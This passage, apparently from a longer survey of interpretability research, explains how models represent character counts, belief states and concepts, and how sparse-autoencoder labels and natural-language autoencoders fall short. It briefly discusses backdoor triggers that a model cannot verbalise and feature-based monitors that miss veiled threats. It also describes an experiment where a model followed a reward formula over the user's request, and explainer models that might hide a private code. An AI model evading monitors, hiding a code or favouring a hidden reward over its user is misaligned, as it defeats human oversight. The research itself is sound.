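In many documents, every line has roughly the same maximum width, so a model predicting the next token has to detect when a line is about to run out. This is hard because the model receives a list of tokens with no information about how many characters each contains. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) explains much of how Claude 3.5 Haiku does it.

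In one example, lines are limited to 50 characters, and the current line, which ends in "called", has used 42, leaving eight. The word "tin" and the space before it take four characters, so they fit. "Aluminum" and its space take nine, so the model should start a new line. To choose correctly, the model needs the current line's character count, the width of the earlier lines, the difference between the two, and the length of the next word.

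The researchers averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages lie along a winding curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of the variation among them. The curve is a compromise between placing the counts along a straight line and giving each count its own direction. On a straight line, the model could keep neighbouring counts distinct only by making the activations for high counts enormous. Separate directions would use up 150 dimensions on this one quantity.

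Ten features in the researchers' dictionary, a close relative of a sparse autoencoder, cover overlapping stretches of the curve. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and the ranges get wider at higher counts. For most counts, two features are active, and their relative strengths give the position more exactly than either label could. Suppose, for example, that between 45 and 55 characters one feature's strength falls steadily from 1 to 0 while the next feature's rises from 0 to 1. Strengths of 0.7 and 0.3 would then mean 48 characters. The labels "35 to 55 characters into the line" and "45 to 65 characters into the line" would both be correct, but from the labels alone a reader would know only that the count was between 45 and 55.

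Even those labels were hard to find. Gurnee and colleagues saw dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to line breaks but couldn't tell them apart by reading the passages that activated them. The differences became clear only when they tested the features on text they had wrapped at known widths. An explainer given twenty passages for each feature would probably have labeled many of the features "line breaks in formatted text".

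The curve is also essential to explaining how the model calculates the space left in a line. Attention heads rotate the curve for characters so far relative to a similar curve for line width. This lines up each count with a slightly larger width, so a head responds strongly when the line is nearly full. One head's output alone would not distinguish 5 characters remaining from 17, so several heads use different offsets, and their combined output gives the number remaining.

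Near the end of the network, the number of characters remaining, r, and the length of the next word, w, occupy almost perpendicular sets of directions. The word fits if r − w is at least 0, and this arrangement lets a flat boundary separate the cases where it fits from those where it doesn't. The researchers derived such a boundary from average activations and tested it on real text. Given one place where the line should break and one where it shouldn't, the boundary would rank the two correctly 91% of the time. Replacing the count within the six dimensions, while leaving the rest of the activation unchanged, also changed where the model broke the line.

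"The number of characters since the last line break" still doesn't exactly describe what Claude counts. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted the characters "@@" into the text, some of the counting heads attended to them as well as to the previous line break, and Claude no longer predicted a new line correctly. In records of changes to computer code, "@@" marks a place where it can make sense to restart the count, so Claude had probably learned to treat it as a starting point, which leads to errors in other kinds of text.

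A formula for the curve can be wrong too. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) fitted an idealised helix to a model's activations for counts from 20 to 300, and the helix explained only 18% of the variation. Researchers can detect a formula's errors by calculation, whereas a verbal description such as "something to do with line length" would be hard to prove wrong.

### Belief states

Adam Shai and colleagues (2024) studied a shape with no everyday name in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in Their Residual Stream*. They trained a transformer on sequences from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and produces tokens with probabilities that depend on its current state. Someone who sees only the tokens can't know the current state, but can work out the probability of each state. This list of probabilities is called a belief state,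 and it contains all the information that past tokens give about future ones.

Take a made-up process with three states, A, B and C. Each state produces its own letter (a, b or c) with probability 0.8 and each of the other two letters with probability 0.1. After each letter, the process stays in the same state with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves to one of the others at random. An observer starts with a probability of 1/3 for each state and does the following after each letter:

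1. Multiply each state's probability by the chance that it would produce that letter.
2. Divide by the total, so that the probabilities again add up to 1.
3. Replace each probability p with 0.85p + 0.05, to allow for the possible move.

After "a", the belief state is (0.73, 0.135, 0.135). If "b" follows, it becomes (0.37, 0.52, 0.11). If "a" had followed "b" instead, it would be (0.52, 0.37, 0.11), because recent letters count for more.

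Three probabilities that add up to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle, with a corner for each state. The point jumps as each token arrives, and it generally reaches only some parts of the triangle. In the case Shai and colleagues studied, the points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. They predicted, and then found, that the network's activations had the same shape.

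An explainer that labelled one direction in this space from its most active passages would have only strings of letters with no obvious theme to work from. But one sentence describes the whole shape exactly: each point gives the probability of each hidden state, given the tokens so far. A reader needs some probability theory to understand that sentence, but it uses only concepts that people already have.

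The experiment shows that a strange-looking shape can have a precise meaning. It is weaker evidence that researchers could work out what such a shape means in a real language model. Shai and colleagues could calculate the fractal before looking for it because they knew the hidden process. Engels and colleagues call this a toy setting, and nobody has a list of the hidden states behind ordinary English. The weekday results also suggest that trained models may represent uncertainty in other ways. If a model mixed its points for Monday and Tuesday in proportion to their probabilities, its activations would move along the straight line between them. Llama's activations instead mostly stayed near one day's spoke and moved towards the centre.

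### Finding a shape without knowing the quantity

Engels and colleagues could plot a circle because they recognised the days of the week. To find unfamiliar shapes, researchers need a method that doesn't begin with a named quantity. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) offers a theoretical basis for one. It proposes that the angle between two activations reflects how far apart the values they represent are along the underlying shape. If so, researchers could order passages by linking each one to those with the most similar activations, without knowing what the order meant.

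This should work best over short distances. When a model packs many values into a few dimensions, the curve has to ripple, as Gurnee and colleagues found with character counts. As two counts move apart, the similarity between their activations falls, rises a little, and falls again. So two slightly similar activations might represent counts that are moderately close or much further apart.

Sparse autoencoders offer another starting point, though they can divide up a shape in several ways. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three outcomes:

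- **Capture:** a small, fixed group of features is active everywhere on the shape, and their strengths act as coordinates.
- **Tiling:** each feature covers its own part of the shape, as with the character counts.
- **Dilution:** many redundant features overlap, some covering a narrow range and others a broad one.

In real models they mostly found dilution, which they think explains several familiar problems with sparse autoencoders. For instance, training the same autoencoder twice often gives different features, which would be unsurprising if there were many equally good ways to tile one curve. They also warn that anyone who inspects the features one at a time may fail to find a meaning or "hallucinate a spurious one".

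Their method for finding shapes looks at which features tend to be active together. It records each feature i as sᵢ = 1 if it is active and 0 if it isn't, and fits a model from physics, the Ising model, in which the probability of a whole pattern of activity is proportional to

exp(Σ hᵢsᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ).

The number hᵢ accounts for how common feature i is. The number Jᵢⱼ is positive if features i and j are active together more often than the rest of the model would predict, and negative if they are active together less often. Negative values matter too, because features that cover distant parts of the same curve are almost never active together. A group of features with strong positive or negative links may belong to one shape, which researchers can plot by rebuilding the activations from that group alone.

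The method recovered both the groups and the shapes in artificial data made from known shapes. Bhalla and colleagues report that in a language model it found shapes they already knew about and some new ones. They found that similar directions, which Engels and colleagues relied on, aren't always enough to identify a shape. But they consider any search based on existing sparse autoencoders unreliable, because so many features respond to a mixture of things.

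A plotted curve may also suggest more than the data support, because researchers fit a smooth line through a limited number of observed points. Gupta and colleagues' results show that the stretches between those points may have no meaning in the model, so researchers have to check whether any real text produces activations there.

### When the coordinate has no name

A sentence and a formula describe each of these shapes reasonably well. Labelling each dictionary entry separately failed to capture them, and the structured label languages and operand plots described earlier have the same problem when people apply them to one feature at a time. A labelling pipeline could instead describe a group of features together, for example as "ten features that track the number of characters since the last line break", and give the formula for the curve. The results on shapes are therefore good evidence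 against relying on lists of short labels, but they do little to show that some concepts are beyond human language.

A curve would be harder to describe if some quantity clearly varied along it but nobody recognised that quantity. Researchers mostly publish shapes they understood, as they do with features, so published examples can't show how common such curves are. Engels and colleagues scored 1,000 groups of GPT-2 features on how likely they were to be truly multi-dimensional, and eight groups scored higher than the one for the days of the week. They say they don't know whether they failed to interpret some of the high-scoring groups or whether there are few interpretable shapes to find.

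The character count shows why such a group of features shouldn't be called alien too quickly. Before Gurnee and colleagues tested the features on specially wrapped text, the group might well have met all three of Pierucci and colleagues' criteria for a candidate xeno-representation: researchers could find the features repeatedly, changing them had consistent effects, and the available descriptions were vague. Yet the features turned out to track the number of characters, which people can easily count.

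Even if people couldn't name the quantity a curve represents, they could place any passage on the curve and say which of two passages was further along. They couldn't say how much further in any natural unit, because stretching or squeezing the scale would describe the same curve equally well. On a surface, even the choice of axes is partly arbitrary. Bhalla and colleagues describe the surface they found for colours in terms of hue and lightness, but other pairs of coordinates would locate the same points. A closed loop might suggest that the quantity repeats, but this is weak evidence, because correlations in the training data can produce a loop even if the model never treats the quantity as cyclical.

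To identify the quantity, researchers would have to vary the text in a controlled way and see what moved the activation along the curve, as Gurnee and colleagues did with line width. If the quantity were truly unfamiliar, they might not know what to vary. Even so, an unexplained curve would be easier to investigate than a single unexplained feature, because researchers could derive more predictions from it. For example, if a passage falls between two others on the curve, its effect on the model's output should fall between theirs. If many such predictions failed, that would suggest that the points on the curve were unrelated.

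## Labels that almost fit

A near-miss feature behaves much like the concept in its label but differs from it systematically, so the label looks right until somebody tests the cases where the two differ. Until then, researchers have no warning that their explanation is wrong, whereas researchers who can't name the quantity that varies along a curve know that they haven't explained it.

A feature whose label almost fits may mislead people more than one that nobody can name. Suppose a developer monitors a model with a feature labelled "threats", which is active on open threats but never on veiled ones such as "it would be a shame if something happened to your shop". The developer would have had no reason to rely on the feature without a label, but now takes its inactivity as evidence that the model isn't threatening anybody. Running the monitor on more text won't help, because it misses veiled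 threats every time.

### Two tests of a label

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, sets two conditions that part of a network must meet to represent a concept:

- **Coactivation:** the part is active on instances of the concept.
- **Functional role:** removing or changing the part removes or changes the concept's role in the network's predictions.

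For example, part of a network represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds, and if removing it makes the network fail at sums it used to get right.

These conditions give two tests of a label. For the input test, researchers collect texts with and without the concept and check which ones activate the feature. For the output test, they amplify or suppress the feature and check whether the concept becomes more or less prominent in what the model writes.

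A feature can pass the first test and fail the second. Freiesleben discusses work from 2017 that matched units in image classifiers to concepts by comparing where a unit was active in a picture with where people had marked the object. An overlap of only 4% was enough for a match, and in one network up to 37 units matched "airplane". A follow-up found that removing units reduced performance on the affected class by only about 8% on average, although in one case the loss was 50%. Freiesleben takes this as evidence that most of the units didn't represent the concepts they had matched.

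### Precision and recall

A feature can fail the input test in two ways, which precision and recall measure separately. Suppose a text has 3,000 tokens about coffee. A feature labelled "coffee" is active on 1,000 of the text's tokens, and 900 of those are about coffee.

precision = 900 / 1,000 = 90%

recall = 900 / 3,000 = 30%

When this feature is active, the text is very probably about coffee, but its inactivity is little evidence that the text is about something else, because it is inactive on 2,100 of the coffee tokens. An explainer that writes labels from the strongest examples is shown only passages on which the feature is active, so it can estimate precision but not recall. It may even overestimate precision, because if the 100 errors are all among the feature's weaker responses, the twenty strongest passages will all be about coffee.

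In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang and colleagues measured both kinds of error for 300 labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, all with correlation scores of at least 0.8. On average, a neuron was active on 64% of the test examples that fitted its label, and only 50% of the examples on which it was active fitted the label. (The paper calls the first figure precision and the second recall, the reverse of the coffee example, because it treats the label as a prediction of the neuron's activity.) A neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". The test was strict because it counted any activity above zero, but GPT-4's labels still scored 0.56 on a combined measure of precision and recall, compared with zero for randomly assigned labels.

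A high correlation score can hide such errors. For example, a neuron might be active only on "2000" but have the label "the years 2000 and 2001". Suppose the label is scored on ten passages, the five that activate the neuron most strongly and five chosen at random. If one passage in 1,000 mentions 2001, the chance that any of the five random passages does is about 0.5%. The label would almost certainly get a perfect score, even though one of the two years it names is wrong.

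Vague wording also makes a label harder to prove wrong. More than 30% of GPT-4's labels contained the phrase "related to". One label, "mentions of pizza and related food items", might cover all Italian food or only the ingredients of a pizza. If the neuron were active on "lasagne", some readers would call the label wrong and others wouldn't.

A neuron's label can also depend on the text used to choose it. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues studied neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google. The examples that activated a neuron most strongly often suggested one simple concept, but examples from another dataset suggested a different one. They called this an interpretability illusion and advised researchers to test their labels on several datasets. *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), a survey, gives an average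 of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets. It also reports that BERT's activations for sentences from different datasets formed separate clusters, so the strongest examples from one dataset may cover only a small part of the range of text that activates a neuron.

### Coffee and coffins

That early work was on individual neurons, which are often a poor unit of analysis. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tested whether SAE features do better. They tried to reproduce Anthropic's 2024 results on Claude 3 Sonnet using an open model, Llama 3.1 8B. They used a public SAE for each of the model's 32 layers, with about 32,000 features per SAE. OpenAI's o4-mini had written the feature labels.

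Some features behaved as their labels suggested. One in layer 18, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, but not on a few specialist words such as "ristretto". Amplifying it made the model complete "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. A feature for regret and sadness and another for phrases like "would have" also matched their labels, both in what activated them and in what amplifying them did.

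Others were near misses.

| Label | What the feature responded to |
|---|---|
| "references to coffee" | The token "coff", in "coffin" as well as "coffee shop" |
| "the word 'Morocco' and its variations or related concepts" | The letters "mor", including in "morsel" and "morals" |
| "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" | The word "exposure", including in photography |
| "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" | Words after "cup of" or "drank", including "poison" |
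| "words related to coffee" | Of the coffee words tested, only "frappuccino" and "arabica" |

The coffin case is the clearest, because both tests support the same correction. The researchers suppressed the feature and gave the model an unfinished sentence about five people at a funeral who "lowered the". The unaltered model wrote about a coffin. The altered model wrote about the same object but used words such as "casket", so suppressing the feature had removed a string of letters while leaving the idea of a coffin intact.

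Ronge and colleagues think such cases undermine the claim that SAEs extract human-like concepts. These cases are a problem for the labels, but they don't show that Llama has concepts people lack. "Words containing the token 'coff'" is an ordinary English description, and the structured label languages described earlier could express it more briefly.

The team also found five features in layer 18 with labels about coffee, and tried to tell them apart. For each label, they chose ten words or phrases that should suit it especially well, such as "WiFi" for "references to cafés and coffee culture". They then measured how strongly all five features responded to each set. If the labels were accurate, each feature should have responded most strongly to its own set, relative to the others. That happened for only two of the five sets, compared with one expected by chance. The café feature responded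 clearly more than the others to café terms, so its label was informative. The feature for "wine and coffee" did badly even on its own set, probably because the terms lacked the "cup of" or "drank" that it needs.

Identical labels were no more reliable. Three features in different layers, including the coffin feature, all had the label "references to coffee", but they differed in what activated them and in how they changed the model's output.

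A few features had labels that were wrong on almost every token. One feature, labelled as references to climate change, was active on 96.67% of all tokens. If 1% of the tokens in a text were about climate change, the label's precision could be no more than about 1%. Its recall might still be excellent, so researchers who measured only recall would miss the problem.

Ronge and colleagues present their cases as examples, not a representative sample, so the study can't show how common near misses are. They argue that even a few failures this easy to find are concerning in a safety-critical setting. That concern is reasonable for anyone who plans to rely on a label without testing it, though a developer who needed only a handful of features could test their labels first.

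### When the concept has the wrong effect

The output test produced stranger results. Ronge and colleagues amplified a feature labelled "mentions of tennis and related terms" and had the model complete "My favorite sport is". The unaltered model chose baseball. The steering coefficient sets how strongly the researchers amplify a feature. At a coefficient of 1 the model chose soccer, and at 2 it chose tennis. Amplifying a feature about coffee and health produced coffee at a coefficient of 5 but "a simple cup of hot tea" at 6, and at 8 the model's grammar began to break down. Amplifying a feature for "pigeons and airborne topics" changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin. Each result is a single short continuation, so chance may explain some of the oddities, though the robin appeared at three different coefficients.

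Other researchers had already found that a feature can track a concept without much effect on the model. Menon and Krueger (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained small models on artificial languages whose rules are known exactly, such as strings of correctly nested brackets. Some SAE features correlated with properties of the input but had no causal effect on the model's computation. Huang and colleagues got a similar result for GPT-2 XL's neurons. If a neuron represents years, copying its value from "The year after 2000 is" into "The year after 2023 is" should make the model answer 2001. In such tests, neurons chosen by their labels did no better on most tasks than neurons chosen at random.

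*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a small audit of SAEs trained on data with known features. The audit scored each match between a known feature and a dictionary entry by the similarity of their directions, then removed the entry to see what changed. Similarity and the effect of removal correlated at 0.66. One entry had a similarity of 0.92, above the usual threshold of 0.90 for a successful match, but it was never active when the feature it was matched to was present.

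However, failing the output test doesn't always make a label wrong. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) argues that some features mainly analyse the input while others mainly affect the output, and that steering works well with the second kind. By Freiesleben's standard, a feature that only analyses the input doesn't fully represent its concept, but its label may still accurately describe what it detects.

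A feature's effect can also depend on the context. Hoang (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same feature in many contexts and compared how the model's predictions changed. Few features had a consistent effect. Unlike features tied to fixed information, such as a factual attribute, those associated with context-dependent operations had mostly diffuse effects. A topic label would fit such a feature poorly, even if the topic appeared in all its strongest examples.

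### A bad label, a flawed dictionary or a machine concept

Ronge and colleagues found that their "exposure" feature covered photography, and asked whether the feature, the label or the steering was wrong. Apart from steering errors, a label that almost fits has three likely explanations.

The label may be wrong. The coffin feature may have a better description that the explainer missed, perhaps because it tends to produce labels about familiar topics. If so, a new label would solve the problem without any change to the feature.

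Alternatively, the SAE may have divided up the model's activity badly. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) identified one way that training an SAE produces features that almost fit their labels. A feature in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B seemed to track whether a word starts with S. It was active on most such words but not on "short", which has a feature of its own.

The cause is that researchers train SAEs to use as few features as possible. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and w the direction for everything else about the word "short". The SAE has to rebuild s + w, and it can do this in two ways:

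- One feature has direction s and another has direction w, and both are active on "short".
- The "short" feature has direction s + w and is active alone.

Both encodings rebuild the activation perfectly, but the second uses one feature instead of two, so training favours it. The "short" feature absorbs the general one, and the general feature then has an exception that no one would guess from its label.

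In an artificial example with four known features, the SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. Absorption appeared when one feature could occur only together with another, as "short" can occur only with "starts with S". In Gemma, the "short" feature pointed only slightly in the S direction, about a fifth as much as the main feature did, but it was about five times as strong on this word, so it contributed about as much in that direction. Removing the "short" feature greatly reduced the model's ability to identify the word's first letter. When Chanin and colleagues first took the S direction out of the feature, removing the rest made no significant difference.

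"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. Absorption could also explain the 2,100 coffee tokens that the imaginary feature missed, if "espresso" and "latte" had features of their own. Gemma itself can identify the first letter of "short", so the near miss on that word comes from the SAE and not from the model's concepts.

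Later work confirms that SAE design matters. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) trained several types of SAE on a model of a simple artificial grammar, and in all but one, some features were active together across different parts of speech. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) compared designs on synthetic data and found that the type that rebuilt activations most accurately did not score best on measures of feature quality.

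The remaining explanation is that the model uses a category that overlaps a human one without matching it. Freiesleben gives the example of a network that tells sweaters from shoes by a texture typical of sweaters, which people don't rely on. A feature for that texture might get the label "sweaters", even though it wouldn't activate on an outline drawing of a sweater and would activate on a scarf with the same texture. Freiesleben speculates that there are probably many more useful concepts that humans don't use than ones they do.

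A machine concept with no human equivalent can still be described in words. The feature that responds to "cup of poison" may well be an example, since it seems to group whatever the text presents as a drink. People don't usually class poison with wine and coffee, but they can easily understand the grouping once somebody points it out.

### Telling the explanations apart

When a feature doesn't activate on a case its label covers, researchers can first check whether the feature's direction is present in the model's activation. For "short", the S direction was present even though the S feature was inactive, which suggests the dictionary is at fault. If the direction is absent, the model isn't using that representation there, and the label is probably too broad. Training a second SAE is a weaker check. Absorption results from concepts nesting inside one another, so a new dictionary could easily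 have the same gap.

Contrast examples, which are texts that differ in only one respect, help to find a better label because any change in the feature's activity has an obvious cause. Comparing a feature's response to "coffin" with its responses to "coffee", which has similar spelling, and "casket", which has a similar meaning, can help show whether it responds to spelling or meaning. Ronge and colleagues used "coffee from Africa" and "zebras from Africa" to show that another feature responded to "Africa" only near coffee. However, people have to think of the contrasts. They would probably try spelling, topic and language, and could miss a boundary that follows none of these.

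Researchers can avoid this problem by examining weak activations, because the examples come from the feature itself. In the coffee example, a random sample of 20 of the 1,000 active tokens would include at least one of the 100 errors about 88% of the time, even if the 20 strongest included none. Researchers also need to sample coffee tokens on which the feature is inactive, or they won't see which uses of coffee it misses. But weak activity is harder to interpret. It may be interference from other features, in which case expanding the label to cover it would make the label worse.

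Another approach is to label a feature by its effect on the model's output. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues tested two ways of doing this in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025). One multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activation into token scores, which shows the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses. The other amplifies the feature on random text and records which tokens' scores change most. In both, an explainer turns the list of tokens into a label.

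Each label then went through an input test and an output test. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that fitted the label and five that didn't, and the label passed if the feature was more active on average in the first five. For the output test, another model used the label to pick which of three text samples the feature had influenced. Labels written from inputs usually did better on the input test, and labels written from outputs did better on the output test, often by a wide margin. Labels that combined both kinds of evidence generally did best.

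One feature was active on sentences about competition in business, and amplifying it made the model write about war. Neither "business competition" nor "war" describes it well, but together they suggest trade wars and bidding wars. A label based only on the inputs would have seemed to almost fit, even though the feature has an ordinary description.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features. The labels were similar in 41% of cases, and in 46% they complemented each other or one was a more general version of the other. In the other 13% they had no clear relation, even though the labels had passed both tests. Those features would be a good place to look for unfamiliar concepts, though some are probably mixtures.

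But passing these tests is weak evidence that a label is accurate. The coffee feature with 30% recall would probably pass the input test. If each of the five coffee sentences independently had a 30% chance of activating it, there would be an 83% chance that at least one did, which would be enough to pass if the neutral sentences didn't activate it. Output labels also depend on the model's vocabulary. Gur-Arieh and colleagues expect these labels to work poorly for features that words don't naturally express, such as those that track a token's position, and they would presumably also work poorly for a concept that has no word.

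## How much of a network's internal state survives translation into text

Even if every label in a dictionary were accurate, the labelled features might account for only part of what a network represents. To test how much words can cover, researchers can describe a whole activation in text and then try to rebuild it from the description alone. A description can fall short for ordinary reasons, so the part they fail to rebuild is not necessarily something words cannot express.

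### From an activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built a system of this kind at Anthropic. It consists of two language models that both start as copies of the network under study. The explainer turns an activation into a description of under 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives the description and nothing else, and tries to rebuild the activation. The researchers train the pair as follows:

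1. They run text through the network, record its activations at one layer, and scale each activation to a length of 1.
2. Claude Opus 4.5 writes short summaries of passages. The researchers train the explainer to produce each summary from the activation at the end of the passage, and train the reconstructor to do the reverse. Without this start the explainer writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation as input.
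3. The explainer describes new activations with no summaries to imitate, and the reconstructor rebuilds each activation from its description.
4. After each batch, the researchers adjust the reconstructor to reduce its error. They also use reinforcement learning to make the explainer favour descriptions that led to small errors.

If h is an activation, z its description and R(z) the rebuilt activation, the training reduces

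L = E‖h − R(z)‖²,

which is the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt version. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE),

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always gave the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

FVE was around 0.3 to 0.4 after step 2 and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training. Each doubling of the number of training steps added about the same amount. For Gemma-3-27B, training for a day and a half on 16 GPUs raised FVE from 0.38 to 0.71.

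### Why the missing part isn't a measure of what words can't express

An FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 leaves 20 to 40% of the variance unexplained. Some of this may be content that no text could convey, but several other factors also contribute.

Text length is one limit on how much of a network's internal state survives translation. A 500-token text from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can carry at most about 8,300 bits. For an activation of 4,096 numbers, that is about two bits per number, while the network might store each number in 16 bits. Readable English carries much less than the maximum, because most strings of tokens aren't sentences. A good description can exploit regularities in the activations, but it still has to leave out some detail.

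The explainer may also omit something it could have described, or the reconstructor may misinterpret a good description. Both errors lower FVE, so the score can't be used to tell them apart. FVE was still rising with the logarithm of training, so longer training would probably have recovered more. Some of the variation may also be noise that the network never uses, and a description can omit that without losing anything of interest.

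FVE also gives more weight to large variations than to small ones, whether or not they affect the network's output. Suppose activations vary in only two independent ways, with the topic of a conversation accounting for 90% of the variance and the user's sincerity for 10%. A description of the topic alone would score 0.9 and one of sincerity alone would score 0.1, even if the network's answer depended entirely on sincerity.

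Results for different Claude models suggest that a higher fraction of variance explained (FVE) doesn't always mean more informative descriptions. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE throughout training than those for two smaller models, Haiku 3.5 and Haiku 4.5, but its descriptions did best on four of five tests of whether they revealed information that the activations probably contained. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues caution that the three models differ in too many ways for a clean comparison. Within a single training run, test scores generally rose along with FVE, though on one test Opus improved only from 83% to 86%. FVE therefore seems more useful for tracking one autoencoder through its training than for comparing autoencoders for different networks.

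Rare features hardly affect the fraction of variance explained (FVE). If an unfamiliar feature were active on one token in 10,000 and accounted for half the variance on that token, missing it would lower FVE by only about 0.00005. Even an autoencoder with an FVE of 0.99 could describe none of these features.

### Whether the recovered part has an ordinary meaning

Even the 60 to 80% that the reconstructor recovers may not be expressed in a way people can understand, because the training doesn't require the text to mean the same thing to people as it does to the reconstructor. The two models could develop a private code. For example, the explainer might write "large" when some unnamed feature was active and "big" when it wasn't, and the reconstructor could learn to use the difference. In early experiments without the summaries from step 2, some runs produced garbled text while FVE kept rising.

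To look for such a code in the finished autoencoders, the researchers altered the descriptions and measured how much FVE fell. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French each caused only a small drop, and the drops didn't grow over training. These changes would have broken a code that depended on the choice between "large" and "big", or on the order of the points.

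Two other rewrites lowered FVE substantially. One removed contradictory claims to make the description coherent, and the other condensed it to two or three sentences. The drop may have grown late in training, which could mean that a code was developing. But both rewrites removed information, so FVE would have fallen somewhat even if every word had its ordinary meaning.

These tests are good evidence against a code in the wording, but a code could also be in the content. For example, the explainer might mention rain whenever some unnamed feature was active. A paraphrase or a French translation would still mention rain, so FVE would hardly change, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the network represented rain. This possibility deserves attention because the descriptions contain many false claims about the text the network was processing.

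Editing the descriptions tests their meaning more directly. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet about a man who grabs a carrot. The description of its activation at the end of the first line suggested that it planned to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They rebuilt an activation from each version and added the difference between the two to the model's real activation. When they made this change strong enough, Opus stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house".

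"Mouse" was in the edited text, so the change might simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. A user asked for an odd number, but the model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus usually gave an even number. The researchers edited the descriptions so that even numbers carried a penalty instead of a reward, and used the difference in the same way. Opus then gave odd numbers much more often. The reconstructor seems to map "reward" and "penalty" to roughly their ordinary meanings.

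But the method is far from exact. The rhyme experiment worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd. When the researchers replaced Opus's activation outright with the one rebuilt from the edited text, the rhyme didn't change. The rebuilt activation may have lacked a part that mattered, or the plan may have depended on other layers or tokens.

Even a description that contains no code might not inform a person, because it is written for a reconstructor that contains a copy of the network's layers up to the one under study. If the description quoted the passage that the network was processing, the reconstructor could process the quotation and arrive at nearly the same activation, including any features that nobody can name. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions sometimes do quote the passage. Many passages are too long to quote in full within the limit on descriptions,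 but an example or a comparison could have the same effect.

Similarly, one Jahai speaker could convey to another the smell that petrol and bat droppings share by naming the two, while an English speaker might learn little from the same words. FVE measures how well text can carry a network's state to another copy of the same network. Finding out how much of that state reaches a person would take a separate experiment, such as asking people who had read a description to pick out other passages that the network represents similarly.

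Fraser-Taliente and colleagues discuss two further limits. A description covers one activation at a time, so it might mention Tuesday without revealing that the network arranges the days of the week in a circle. They also suggest that some information may be "unverbalizable", meaning the model can't put it into words. Their example is a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model behave differently when a particular trigger appears in its input. A model may be unable to state its trigger even when other methods can detect it. But the trigger could be an ordinary English word, so this failure would reveal a limit of the model's access to its own workings rather than of English.

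### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured only how much of an activation the model is ready to put into words. Their method, the Jacobian lens, is based on how small changes to an activation in the middle of a network affect the final layer, which the network uses to predict the next token. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in the final activation changes for a small change in each number of the earlier one.

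The effects vary from one passage to another, so the researchers averaged them over 1,000 passages:

J = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t], for t′ ≥ t.

Here h_t is the activation at token t, and h_final,t′ is the final activation at the same token or a later one. The averaging matters because an activation might promote a word in one passage for reasons specific to that passage. If it promotes the word on average, the model is generally disposed to produce that word when the activation is present.

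To read an activation, researchers multiply it by J and then by the matrix that turns final activations into token scores. This gives a ranked list of words the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list at the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 included "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the pattern for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

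The method gives one such pattern, a direction in the activations, for every token in the vocabulary. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues use the term J-space for the set of activations that can be made by adding together a few of these patterns. They usually allow up to 25, because about that many are meaningfully active at a typical token. The nearest point in the J-space accounted for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activations at every layer.

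The J-space holds a small part of the model's internal state but has a disproportionate effect on what the model reports. The researchers recorded Sonnet's activations for many concepts by asking it to talk about each one. They split each concept's pattern into a part inside the J-space, which contained only about 6 to 7% of the variance, and a part outside it. They then told the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and tried to replace its choice with another. Swapping the parts inside the J-space put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the parts outside it did so in only 5%, although the researchers had scaled both changes to the same size.

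### What a model can do with the J-space suppressed

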